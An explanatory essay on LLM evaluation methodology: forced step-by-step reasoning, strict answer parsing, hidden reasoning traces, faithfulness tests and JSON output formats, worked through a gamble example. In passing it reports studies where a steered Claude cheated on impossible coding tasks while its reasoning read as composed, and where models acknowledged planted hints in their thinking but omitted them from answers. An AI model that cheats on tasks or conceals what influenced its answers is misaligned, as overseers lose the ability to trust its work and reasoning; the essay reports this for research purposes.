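# Forced reasoning and strict answer parsing in language-model evaluations, and what visible reasoning shows about why decisions change

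## How an evaluation turns a model's text into a recorded decision

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. To study how a model makes choices, researchers run evaluations in which they send it a fixed set of prompts, then collect and score its replies. When the reply is a choice among options, another program usually does the scoring and has to find the choice in the text. Many evaluations therefore require the model to give its answer in a fixed form, and they also require it to reason in writing first.

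Researchers call a model's written reasoning a chain of thought, whether the model writes it because a prompt asks for it or because it was trained to. In forced reasoning, an evaluation requires the model to write out steps before it answers.

Researchers often add a hint to the prompt, or alter the model's internal state, to see whether its answers change, and then read its reasoning to find out why. Whether that text is reliable evidence of the cause depends a good deal on how the model came to write it and on which text the researcher is reading.

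### A payment or a gamble

In a hypothetical evaluation with 200 scenarios, the model chooses each time between a certain payment (A) and a gamble (B). In one scenario, A pays $50, and B pays $120 with probability one half and nothing otherwise. The amounts and probabilities vary across the other 199. Every prompt includes an instruction to think step by step and end with "Final answer: A" or "Final answer: B".

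No scenario has a correct answer. The gamble above pays 0.5 × $120 = $60 on average, which is more than $50, but someone who dislikes risk can sensibly take the $50. The evaluation measures a preference, namely how often the model gambles. Mistakes in the procedure are therefore harder to notice than in a mathematics test, where the evaluator can check a suspicious result against an answer key.

The evaluation runs through six stages:

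1. Prompt. The evaluator sends the scenario, the instruction to think step by step and the required wording of the last line.
2. Reasoning. The model writes anything from a sentence to several pages about the two options.
3. Final line. The model writes "Final answer: A" or "Final answer: B", if it complies.
4. Extraction. A program searches for that line and takes the letter. Other evaluations read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens A and B, or hand the reply to a second model. A reply that yields no letter is a parse failure.
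5. Recorded choice. One letter per scenario goes into a table, and from here on the text plays no part in the numbers.
6. Comparison. The evaluator repeats everything with one thing changed and sets the two tables side by side.

Suppose every reply yields a letter, and the comparison comes out like this:

| Choice without the change | A with the change | B with the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
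| A | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| B | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The model gambled in 80 of 200 scenarios before and 110 after, so its gambling rate rose from 40% to 55%, an effect of 15 percentage points. A larger share of scenarios, 25%, were flips, meaning that the recorded answer changed. The answer changed to gambling in 40 scenarios and away from it in 10.

Some of those 50 flips may have nothing to do with the change. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so a model that is nearly indifferent between A and B in a scenario can choose A in one run and B in the next. Evaluators have often reduced this noise by setting the temperature, the parameter that controls this randomness, to zero, but that option is disappearing. Current Claude models reject any temperature other than the default, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide to reasoning in Claude. DeepSeek's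 interface accepts the setting but ignores it, according to the company's *Thinking Mode*. An evaluator therefore needs a second run without the change to see how many answers flip anyway. If two identical runs differ on 20 scenarios, a researcher who reads the reasoning behind all 50 flips will try to explain some that the change did not cause.

The two demands on the model have different justifications. Reasoning before answering helps accuracy. Anthropic says that a model answering in a single pass has to get everything right on the first try, with no scratch work and no checking. In the gamble, a model that must reply with a bare letter has to weigh $60 against $50 inside the computation for one token. If it can write "$60" down, it can use that figure in computing every later token. Written reasoning also looks like an explanation, so a researcher who wonders why the model gambled can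 read it.

The fixed final line makes extracting decisions cheap and repeatable. With two conditions, five repeats and four models, 200 scenarios produce 8,000 replies, more than most teams would want to read. A pattern search costs almost nothing to run and always returns the same letter from the same text, while a tired human reader may not.

### Three kinds of intervention

An intervention is a change that a researcher makes to the prompt, the model's internal activations or its weights to see how it affects the answer. A cue is the simplest kind because it is in the prompt. In the running example, the evaluator adds the sentence "A professor of finance who looked at this question prefers B." The model can quote this sentence in its reasoning, and the evaluator can search the reasoning for it.

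Activation steering leaves the prompt alone and changes the numbers inside the model while it writes. Most current language models are stacks of layers. For every token of the text so far, the model holds a long list of numbers, typically thousands of them. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running total is the residual stream, and at the top of the stack it determines the probabilities of the next token. To steer the model, a researcher picks a layer and replaces the list there:

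x' = x + αv

Here x is the residual stream at one token position, v is a vector with the same number of entries that represents a concept, and α sets how strongly to steer toward that concept. A negative α steers away from it. For example, x = (2, −1, 0.5), v = (0, 1, 0) and α = 3 give x' = (2, 2, 0.5), and the later layers compute from x'. In a real model, v rarely has just one nonzero entry, and too large an α tends to ruin the text.

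For Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories whose characters each felt one of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back through the model, recorded its activations and extracted a vector for the pattern characteristic of each emotion. When they added the "desperate" vector during programming tasks with impossible requirements, the model cheated more often. For the gamble, a researcher might build v the same way from stories about people who enjoy risk. This kind of steering typically acts on every token the model writes, so it can affect the reasoning and the letter in the final line separately.

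The remaining kind of intervention, fine-tuning, changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which stay the same from prompt to prompt. A researcher might train the model further on a few hundred scenarios in which the written answer is always B, then compare the result with the original model. Because the change is in the weights, the prompt contains no added sentence to quote, and the researcher cannot switch the intervention off for a single reply as she could with a steering vector.

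### Which reasoning the evaluator can read

An ordinary model that is told to "think step by step" writes its steps in the reply, just above the final line, where the evaluator sees all of them. Developers have trained reasoning models, largely by rewarding correct answers, to write a long trace before the reply begins, whether or not anyone asks. A reasoning model that receives the gamble prompt may therefore reason twice, first in the trace and then in the reply. It may already settle on B in the trace, and the steps in the reply can then be a write-up of that decision.

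As of late 2026, the three largest American providers withhold the reasoning trace. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and its current models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI provides only a summary, on request, and for its latest models it may first require the customer's organisation to be verified. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the interface returns only the final output unless the developer asks for summaries, and even then the summary may be empty if the model did little reasoning. All three companies charge for the full hidden trace.

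Access to Claude's reasoning was once wider. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to an earlier generation of Claude on Amazon's cloud, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, and customers had to contact their account team to get the same from Claude 4 models. Some other developers still make full traces available. DeepSeek returns the chain of thought in a separate field next to the answer. OpenAI publishes the weights of its gpt-oss models, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* includes directions for returning their raw reasoning. OpenAI does not offer this feature for the models it hosts itself.

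For some purposes, a summary is a poor substitute for the full thinking. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, and that may well be right, but a passing mention of a finance professor may not count as a key idea. If the summary of the thinking behind a flipped answer leaves the professor out, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model never mentioned him or the summarising model dropped him.

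Even when an evaluator has all of a model's text, the findings can depend on which part they examine. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 open-weight reasoning models. A keyword search found acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking text and about 28.6% of the answer text. Young takes the gap to suggest that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in what they show the user. The gap may also arise because an answer is usually much shorter than a trace and leaves out most of what the trace contains. Keyword matching is also a crude measure, because a model can repeat a hint without attributing any influence to it.

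Asking for the reasoning in the reply may not get around the summaries. Anthropic warns that several current Claude models may return a refusal when a request tries to draw out their internal reasoning this way. Evaluators also cannot always turn off the hidden reasoning and rely on the steps in the reply. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 do not allow it to be turned off, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject a reasoning effort of "none", and the lowest setting Google lists for Gemini 4 Argon is "low".

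The amount of hidden reasoning also varies between providers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) reports averages from 33 to 2,639 tokens per call under lightweight settings. Claude models that decide when to think may skip it on a simple request, which in the gamble evaluation could leave the evaluator with traces for the hard scenarios and none for the easy ones. A long trace can also use up the token limit before the reply starts, so that the evaluator pays for a response with no final line. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

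### Naming the cause and carrying the effect

Suppose the evaluator has the full text of a flipped answer. In the $50-or-gamble scenario, the model picked A without the professor's remark, reasoning cautiously that the gamble pays nothing half the time and that a certain $50 beats the chance of a little more. With the remark in the prompt, it picked B. The evaluator can ask whether the remark appears in the new reasoning as a factor in the choice (disclosure), and whether the remark changed the answer by changing the reasoning (mediation). Either can easily occur without the other, though people often treat both as a single question of whether the reasoning is "real".

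Suppose the model's new reasoning is that the gamble averages $60, the stakes are small, and an extra $10 on average is worth the risk, with no mention of the professor. To test for mediation, the evaluator puts this reasoning in the original prompt, without the remark, and lets the model write only the final line. It writes B. She then puts the old, cautious reasoning in the prompt with the remark, and the model writes A. The answer follows the reasoning both times, so the remark affects the answer through the reasoning, even though a reader couldn't identify that cause from the reasoning alone. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't help, because every statement in the reasoning is true.

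Suppose instead that the model writes in its new reasoning that a finance professor prefers B, which deserves some weight, but that the gamble pays nothing half the time. Its final line is B. The evaluator again places the old, cautious reasoning under the prompt with the remark, and the model still writes B. The changed reasoning was not needed for the changed answer, because the model can draw on the prompt directly when it writes the last line. The reverse swap, which places the new reasoning under the prompt without the remark, takes more care because reasoning that quotes the professor brings the remark back in. If the evaluator cuts that sentence and the model goes back to A, then nothing else in the reasoning was pushing it towards B, so the reasoning disclosed the remark without mediating its effect on the answer.

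A single pair of swaps is weak evidence when the model samples its tokens at random, so researchers repeat the swaps over many scenarios. They can then use the averages to estimate how much of the effect passes through the text.

Both properties fall under faithfulness, the literature's term for how well stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. No single test measures all of it. Young defines faithfulness as whether models accurately verbalise the factors that influence their outputs, which is disclosure. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young recounts, cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes and looked at how much the answers depended on the text, which is closer to mediation. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other, so a claim that a model's reasoning is "faithful" should name the test used.

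It makes less sense to expect a model to disclose the influence of steering, because the prompt contains nothing for the model to name. Anthropic's researchers found that the "desperate" vector increased cheating, in some cases while the reasoning read as composed and methodical. In those cases, the text did not reveal the vector's effect, but the effect may still have passed through the reasoning. The vector may have changed the arguments the model wrote, and those arguments may have led to the cheating, while the tone stayed even.

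The swaps also require more access than reading the reasoning does, because the evaluator has to put text where the model's own reasoning would go. Anthropic's recent models don't allow this. They reject replies that the user has started, and they require thinking blocks to be returned unaltered. The evaluator could instead paste the reasoning into the user's message, but the model would then read it as someone else's argument. With open weights, the evaluator can put any text in any position.

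## How requiring step-by-step reasoning changes the decision being measured

### The written steps become input

A model that answers the gamble directly computes the probabilities of "A" and "B" from the prompt. A model that reasons first computes them from the prompt plus everything it has just written. With x for the prompt, r for a piece of reasoning and a for the answer, the two designs measure different quantities:

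- Direct answer: p(a | x)
- Answer after reasoning: Σ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r), summed over every r the model might write

The prompts differ a little too, since one tells the model to answer immediately and the other tells it to think step by step.

Suppose that in 70% of runs the model works out the averages and then picks B, the gamble, nine times in ten. In the other 30% it writes mostly about the chance of getting nothing, and then picks B one time in ten. Its overall probability of picking B is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If the evaluator asks for a bare letter, the same model might pick B with probability 0.45. Both numbers are correct, but only the 0.66 depends on which considerations the model tends to write down and how closely its choice then follows them.

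When the model answers with only a letter, all the randomness is in that one token. Requiring reasoning also moves most of the randomness into the text before the answer, so the answer is nearly determined by the final line. An evaluator who reads the probability of B on that line in a single run will see 0.9 or 0.1, and she needs many runs to find that the average is 0.66.

### Where reasoning improves accuracy

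Evaluators usually justify requiring reasoning by its effect on accuracy, which varies greatly by task. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gathered 1,218 comparisons of direct answers with chain of thought from 110 papers. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, models averaged 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. The paper also tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found a similar pattern, with gains of up to 66.9 points on grade-school maths problems and almost none on commonsense questions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where the question or response contained an equals sign.

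Sprague and colleagues trace most of the benefit to execution, which means carrying out a calculation once the model has set it up. In the gamble, execution is multiplying $120 by one half. The model must also decide whether an extra $10 on average is worth the risk of getting nothing, and the accuracy results give no reason to think that written steps improve that part. The researchers also point out that reasoning uses more computation, so a fair comparison would let the direct method use as much, for instance by combining answers from several prompts.

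Most of those models reasoned because they were prompted to. Many newer models have a setting that turns thinking on or off, which allows a cleaner comparison, but the results are still uneven. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compared 12 models with thinking on and off. Thinking raised scores by almost 14 points on each of two tasks, lowered them by 8.9 and 7.4 points on two others, and changed the average across tasks by only 0.9 points. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of character-level operations such as spotting palindromes, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when the prompt contained one worked example. Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way on four tasks where its scores were nearly perfect.

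Results are just as mixed on tasks closer to human judgment. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found that thinking helped in 12 of 14 comparisons when models assigned fine-grained emotion labels, but lowered scores in 36% to 57% of comparisons on simpler sentiment tasks. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts on one test of inferring what other people believe, but did worse in every pairing on another. On logic tasks, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports higher accuracy for thinking models on four of six benchmarks, often because they recovered from errors along the way, but ordinary models did better on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading comprehension.

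A model that does poorly when answering directly may still have what it needs to answer correctly. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested two small, older models on 25 tasks. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 46% when it answered directly and 69% with chain of thought. When they instead rotated the model's internal state once, before it wrote anything, it reached 85% with a tenth of the tokens. However, they built a separate rotation for each question, using states they had already sorted by whether they led to the correct answer. The method therefore can't be used to study preferences, which have no correct answer to sort by.

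Some apparent gains from reasoning may come from how answers are scored. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Kimi-K2.5 labelled text as positive or negative with 3% accuracy when it answered directly and 79% when it reasoned. The researchers tried three versions of the direct prompt and concluded that the model cannot do the task without written steps. But a model that cannot tell positive from negative text should guess and get about half right. A score of 3% suggests instead that the scoring program found almost no usable answers.

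### Judgments without a correct answer

Reasoning can also change the answers while accuracy stays stable. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had models imitate individual survey respondents, and switching on thinking changed accuracy by two points at most. The spread of the answers changed more. Gemma 4's variance ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.93, where 1 means that the imitations vary as much as the real people do. A preference evaluation can report only the distribution of answers, so a shift like that would count as a finding.

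Madur looked for such shifts in moral judgments. He wrote 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos and cases that differ only in the nationality, age or other traits of the people involved. Five models judged each scenario three times in "instant" mode and three times with light reasoning switched on. Of the 3,000 calls, 2,963 returned a parseable reply. In both modes the prompt asked for the verdict first and two or three sentences of reasons afterwards, so the reasons given in instant mode could not influence the verdict. Instant mode is therefore a fair stand-in for direct answering.

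| Model | Reasoning tokens per call | Verdicts that changed | Ethical frameworks that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

The last column refers to the label, such as utilitarian or deontological, that each model gave its own judgment. The two models that reasoned at greatest length changed the most verdicts, but length can't fully explain the changes, since Gemini used over six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and changed fewer verdicts. Gemini's control was also weaker, because its lowest reasoning setting still permits a little.

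Some of these changes are noise. When a model judged the same scenario three times in the same mode, its verdicts differed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios and its framework labels on 4 to 22. Madur removes part of this noise by comparing majority votes, but with only three samples per mode, he has no second batch of instant runs to show how many majorities would change by chance. He interprets the larger changes in frameworks as a sign that reasoning changes how a model labels its rationale more often than it changes the verdict. That may be true, but the labels also varied more within a single mode, and the model had six labels to choose from and only two verdicts.

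Thinking also seemed to bring the models closer together on hard cases. On the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed in instant mode, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. On 4 of the 79 scenarios where they had been unanimous, thinking produced a dissenter. Madur treats the increased agreement as suggestive because it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests he ran. The way he picked the scenarios could also have produced it.

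Even if thinking has no effect, scenarios chosen because the models disagreed once will tend to show more agreement on a second attempt, and scenarios chosen because the models were unanimous can only stay unanimous or become less so. The evidence that thinking made three models more consistent across demographic variants is also weak. It comes from only ten groups of scenarios, and the number of inconsistent groups fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one each for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5.

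Even so, a change of 9% would matter in the gamble evaluation. Decisions would change in 18 of the 200 scenarios without any remark from a professor, which is more than a third of the 50 flips in the running example.

In a much larger study, *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll, and set each question in 625 background situations. They converted the answers into scores on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten values, such as achievement, security and tradition. To measure the effect of reasoning, they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt and subtracted the direct-answer scores from the new ones.

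Hedonism rose by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047, the largest gains, while power fell by 0.014. These shifts are small, since survey answers run from 0 to 1 and one step on a question with four possible answers is about 0.33. A rise of 0.056 is like moving one step on one question in six. Zhang and colleagues report no confidence intervals for the shifts. They conclude that reasoning pushes models towards conservation and self-enhancement, but the fall in power doesn't fit this, because Schwartz counts power as a self-enhancement value.

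They also argue that reasoning reliably moves a model towards human values only if the model has had instruction tuning, the training that teaches it to follow requests. Their tables for the Qwen and Llama families support a weaker claim. After reasoning, 19 of 24 instruction-tuned models were closer to the human average, but so were 16 of 26 models without that training. The distances come from a two-dimensional map of the ten values, and such maps distort distance. The prompt phrase also gives only weak control over whether reasoning models such as GPT-5 reason, because they may do so even before a "direct" answer.

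### The case for a bare answer

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) deliberately excluded reasoning. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, told them to "Respond with only a number", and turned reasoning off. They then read the probabilities each model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first token. They presented all 21 pairs of seven moral principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models.

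They wanted to know whether the choices were transitive. A model that judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect, should judge cruelty worse than disrespect. If it doesn't, no ranking of the principles can describe its choices.

The bare answer suits this question well. One call returns a probability such as 0.55, whereas an evaluator who sampled letters would need about 400 calls to estimate it to within five points. No reasoning text varies between calls, so if swapping the two situations changes the answer, the order is responsible. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Only 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking, and only 8 did when every preference had to reach 90%.

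Direct access to probabilities also let Wasson and colleagues see that averaging can mislead. When they averaged each model's choices over all its sets, four of the five models looked transitive, with nearly the same ranking. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that average ranking matched none of the individual sets. A researcher with only a few sampled letters per pair might well have pooled them and reported a shared moral hierarchy.

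The result therefore covers only answers given before any deliberation, as Wasson and colleagues acknowledge. They leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more transitive. A model that first describes both violations might be less influenced by their order, or it might argue for whichever it read first. The researchers also had to leave out Claude, which doesn't provide token probabilities. Measuring the probabilities after a reasoning trace would not fix the design, because each measurement would depend on one sampled trace, as with the 0.9 and 0.1 in the gamble.

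### When an intervention works differently with reasoning

So far the comparison has been between two ways of asking the same question. An evaluator who studies an intervention has a further problem, because the intervention may have a different effect under each. In the running example, where the model had to reason, the professor's remark raised the gambling rate from 40% to 55%. Suppose the evaluator repeats the experiment with bare letters:

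| | Without the remark | With the remark | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare letter | 35% | 60% | +25 points |
| Reasoning first | 40% | 55% | +15 points |

The interaction between reasoning and the remark is

(effect with reasoning) − (effect without reasoning) = 15 − 25 = −10 points

The remark's effect is two fifths smaller when the model has to reason. A researcher who compared the 35% from one experiment with the 55% from another would attribute a 20-point effect to the remark, which doesn't match its effect in either experiment.

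Two hundred scenarios are enough to show that the remark has an effect in each mode, but barely enough to show that the effect differs between modes, because interactions are harder to estimate than single effects. With reasoning, 40 scenarios flipped towards gambling and 10 away from it, so the 15-point effect has a standard error of about 3.4 points. If 60 flipped towards gambling and 10 away from it in the bare-letter mode, the standard error for that effect is about 3.8 points. Treating the two errors as independent, the interaction has a standard error of √(3.4² + 3.8²) ≈ 5.1 points, and its 95% interval runs from about −20 to 0.

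The interaction also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. Suppose a remark raises the gambling rate from 50% to 70% when the model answers with only a letter, and from 90% to 95.5% when it reasons first. The interaction is −14.5 points, yet the remark multiplies the odds of gambling by about 2.3 in both modes. The rate rises by fewer points with reasoning because it starts at 90% and has less room to rise. Evaluators with rates near 0% or 100% should report the odds too.

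Zhang and colleagues found evidence that real interactions can differ in sign. They varied the economic pressure, social norms, hierarchy and risk to the community in their background situations, each at five intensities. They then estimated the models' responsiveness, meaning how steeply the value scores changed as the intensity rose. With reasoning, responsiveness to economic, normative and hierarchical situations fell by 10% to 14%, while responsiveness to risk rose by 13%. Overall responsiveness fell from 1.58 to 1.39. They report this as an 8% drop, but it works out to 12%, which matches the average ratio of 0.88 they report elsewhere.

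If something similar held for gambles, reasoning could reverse the order of two interventions. Suppose that when the model answers with only a letter, an appeal to social norms moves the gambling rate by 12 points and a warning about risk moves it by 10. With reasoning, the appeal would move it by about 12 × 0.88 = 10.6 points and the warning by 10 × 1.13 = 11.3, making the warning the stronger intervention. Value scores are not gambling rates, and the percentages again come without confidence intervals, so this example justifies testing for an interaction but not correcting for one. A single correction factor of 0.88 would also lower the estimate for the risk warning, when reasoning would raise it.

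An intervention can also change how much the reasoning matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports at least one consequential step in 58% of ordinary responses, but in only 15% of responses to prompts with a cue such as "an expert thinks the answer is B". A step counted as consequential if it durably shifted the estimated outcome of the response by at least 0.1. With the cue, the outcome was mostly fixed before the model had written much. An evaluator who requires reasoning in both conditions may therefore be comparing answers that depend on the reasoning steps with answers that barely depend on them.

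When a researcher adds an activation steering vector at every token the model writes, requiring reasoning increases the amount of steering. A single-letter answer receives the vector about once, while an answer after 500 tokens of reasoning receives it about 500 times, and each steered token influences the next. The same steering strength α is therefore a quite different intervention with reasoning than without it, so a larger effect with reasoning doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning made the model more suggestible.

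### Which claims need both designs

A claim about how a deployed system behaves needs only the evaluation design that matches the deployment. If a bank's assistant reasons before it advises customers, the evaluator should let it reason at the same effort setting and measure the effect of the professor's remark under those conditions. If the bank uses a model to assign "A" or "B" to thousands of applications without reasoning, the evaluator should measure the effect on bare-letter answers, because the 15-point effect found with reasoning would understate the risk.

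Testing a claim about reasoning itself requires all four cells of the table. "Reasoning makes the model resist authority" is a claim about the interaction, so a small effect in the reasoning row isn't enough to support it. The effect may be just as small when the model answers with only a letter. Claims about a model's character also require both designs, because saying that a model is risk-averse, or ranks care above loyalty, implies that the preference doesn't depend on whether the model wrote a paragraph first. If the two designs give different results, an accurate report includes both preferences and the conditions under which each appeared.

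Comparisons between models need to use the same reasoning mode throughout. Even that may not be enough, because Madur's models differed widely in how much they reasoned under light settings. For current models that don't allow reasoning to be switched off, the evaluator can only compare a low setting with a higher one. That can show whether more reasoning changes the effect of the remark, but not what the model would have chosen without reasoning.

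## How a required output format affects reasoning

The gamble evaluation asks for very little formatting, only a last line with the chosen letter. Other evaluations require the whole reply to be a JSON object, which is text arranged in named fields that a program can read directly. The prompt then includes a schema listing the fields, and a reply might look like this:

{"reasoning": "The gamble averages $60, which beats a certain $50.", "choice": "B"}

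A required format such as JSON makes the model write its reasoning inside quotation marks, escape any quotation marks within it, and close every bracket. Researchers use the term "format tax" for the score with free-form output minus the score under a required format. Published estimates for Claude Haiku 4.5 on maths problems range from slightly below zero to 36 points.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

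An evaluator can ask for JSON in the prompt, which the model may not follow, or enforce it through constrained decoding, in which a program blocks any token the format doesn't allow at each step. The request changes the model's input, while constrained decoding limits which tokens it can pick. Evaluators often do both at once, so a lower score in JSON doesn't show which one caused the drop.

Blocking tokens means setting their probability to zero and scaling up the rest. If p(t | s) is the model's probability of writing token t after the text s, then

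p_masked(t | s) = p(t | s) / Z(s) if the format allows t after s, and 0 otherwise

where Z(s) is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. This looks like a way of sampling from the model's valid outputs, but it usually isn't.

Suppose the "choice" field accepts two values, "sure payment" and "gamble". Without constraints, the model begins with "sure" 50% of the time, writes "gamble" 30% of the time, and begins with something else the other 20%. After "sure", it mostly writes "thing" and writes "payment" only 20% of the time, so the probability that it writes "sure payment" is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

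| Value | No constraint | Keep only valid outputs | Mask each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| sure payment | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| gamble | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

If the evaluator discarded every invalid output, three quarters of the rest would be gambles. With masking, the model picks "sure" with probability 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, after which "payment" is the only allowed continuation. Most outputs that began with "sure" would have been invalid, but the mask at the first token doesn't account for that. To sample correctly, the program would have to weight each token by the probability that the model would then complete a valid output, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a larger example in which masking makes 17 equally likely valid strings unequally likely. The problem disappears if every permitted answer is a single token, such as A or B,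 and the output stops there.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking the answer can't make a correct answer less likely if the prompt and reasoning stay fixed and the correct answer is valid in the required format. Masking divides the probability of that answer by the product of the Z values at each step, and no Z is greater than 1. In the example, "sure payment" rises to 0.10 / (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.625 and "gamble" rises to 0.30 / 0.8 = 0.375.

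Both probabilities rose, as the proof requires, but the model's preference reversed. The guarantee is useful for a maths test but doesn't protect a preference evaluation, whose result is the ratio between the two probabilities. It also doesn't extend to a mask that covers the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the effect of such a mask depends on which lines of reasoning it removes.

### Putting the answer before the reasoning

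A model writes the fields of a JSON object from left to right, so their order determines what the choice can depend on. With x, r and a for prompt, reasoning and answer, as before:

- Reasoning field first: the model draws r from p(r | x), then a from p(a | x, r)
- Choice field first: the model draws a from p(a | x), then r from p(r | x, a)

When the choice comes first, the model answers directly, and the reasoning can only justify that answer afterwards. The model that gambled with probability 0.66 after reasoning and 0.45 when it gave only a letter would gamble at something like the lower rate, even though every reply contained the paragraph of reasoning the evaluator had asked for. The error is easy to miss because programs that read JSON look up fields by name, so the order of the fields doesn't change the parsed record.

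In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, one of the first large studies of output formats, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked models to join the last letters of several words, which is hard to do without working through them. In JSON mode, a provider setting that guarantees valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reason in every reply and scored 1.8%. It scored 25.2% when the prompt merely asked for JSON and 56.7% when it replied in ordinary text.

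Leaving out the reasoning field similarly lowers accuracy. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave GPT-4o hard maths problems, and it solved 17% with a schema that had only an answer field and 59% when a reasoning field came first. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 10% when a setting forced it to reply through a function call, because it wrote the function's arguments without any reasoning.

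The remedy is to put the reasoning field first and check the order in the raw text. *Prove What You Can* (2026) begins every object in a multi-part logic schema with a free-text reasoning field. Accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary chain of thought on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. Field order should matter less for a model that reasons in a separate trace, because the trace comes before the whole object.

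### Early results on reasoning and classification

Tam and colleagues tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, with nine variations of each prompt. They compared ordinary text with JSON and two other formats, XML and YAML. These are the average scores for grade-school maths and for a medical task in which the model picks one of 49 diseases:

| Model | Maths, text | Maths, JSON | Diagnosis, text | Diagnosis, JSON |
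|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 41.6 | 60.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 44.1 | 55.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 23.4 | 33.8 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 12.0 | 23.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5 | 84.2 | 22.9 | 53.0 |

Three of the models lost over 25 points in maths, and all five gained in diagnosis. The paper became known for the losses, but the largest, Claude 3 Haiku's in maths, is partly a parsing problem. The parser failed on about 60% of the model's JSON replies, and the same model scored 87.0 when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying a schema. Parsing can't explain all the losses, because Llama 3 8B fell from 70.1 to 28.0 on the last-letter task with almost no parse failures.

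The gains are harder to explain. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps classification by narrowing the possible answers, and Gemini's diagnosis score reached 84.9 in that mode. But JSON mode, as they describe it, guarantees only that the output is valid JSON, so a model could still name a made-up disease. They also mention that replies in ordinary text may cause more parsing errors, which could explain part of the gain without any improvement in diagnosis. Not every classification task benefited. On a task about stereotypes, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 65.3 to 39.5.

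### How much of the loss comes from the request

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tried to separate the performance lost by requesting a format from the performance lost by enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed ones, with thinking switched off, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX as output formats. The tasks were 500 competition maths problems (MATH-500), 198 graduate science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing assignments. Every schema was simple, with a reasoning section followed by an answer, and the models could write up to 8,192 tokens.

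For the three tasks with correct answers, six models, four required formats and two decoding methods give 144 comparisons with free-form output. Each comparison tests whether the number of questions the model got right only in free form differs from the number it got right only in the required format by more than chance would explain. The required format made the model significantly worse in 72 comparisons and significantly better in 4. If formats had no effect, about 7 of the 144 would be significant by chance, split between better and worse.

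The losses were concentrated in maths, where 40 of 48 comparisons were significantly worse, and logic puzzles, where 26 of 48 were. Only 6 were significantly worse on science questions, although that test had 198 questions and was less able to detect a small loss. Essays written in LaTeX also got lower scores from another model, even after the researchers had stripped out the markup.

Requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Pooling the two decoding methods gave 72 combinations of model, task and format. Of these, 39 showed a significant effect of some kind, and 36 of those 39 already showed it from the request alone. Enforcement raised the share of replies in the correct format from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free-form replies.

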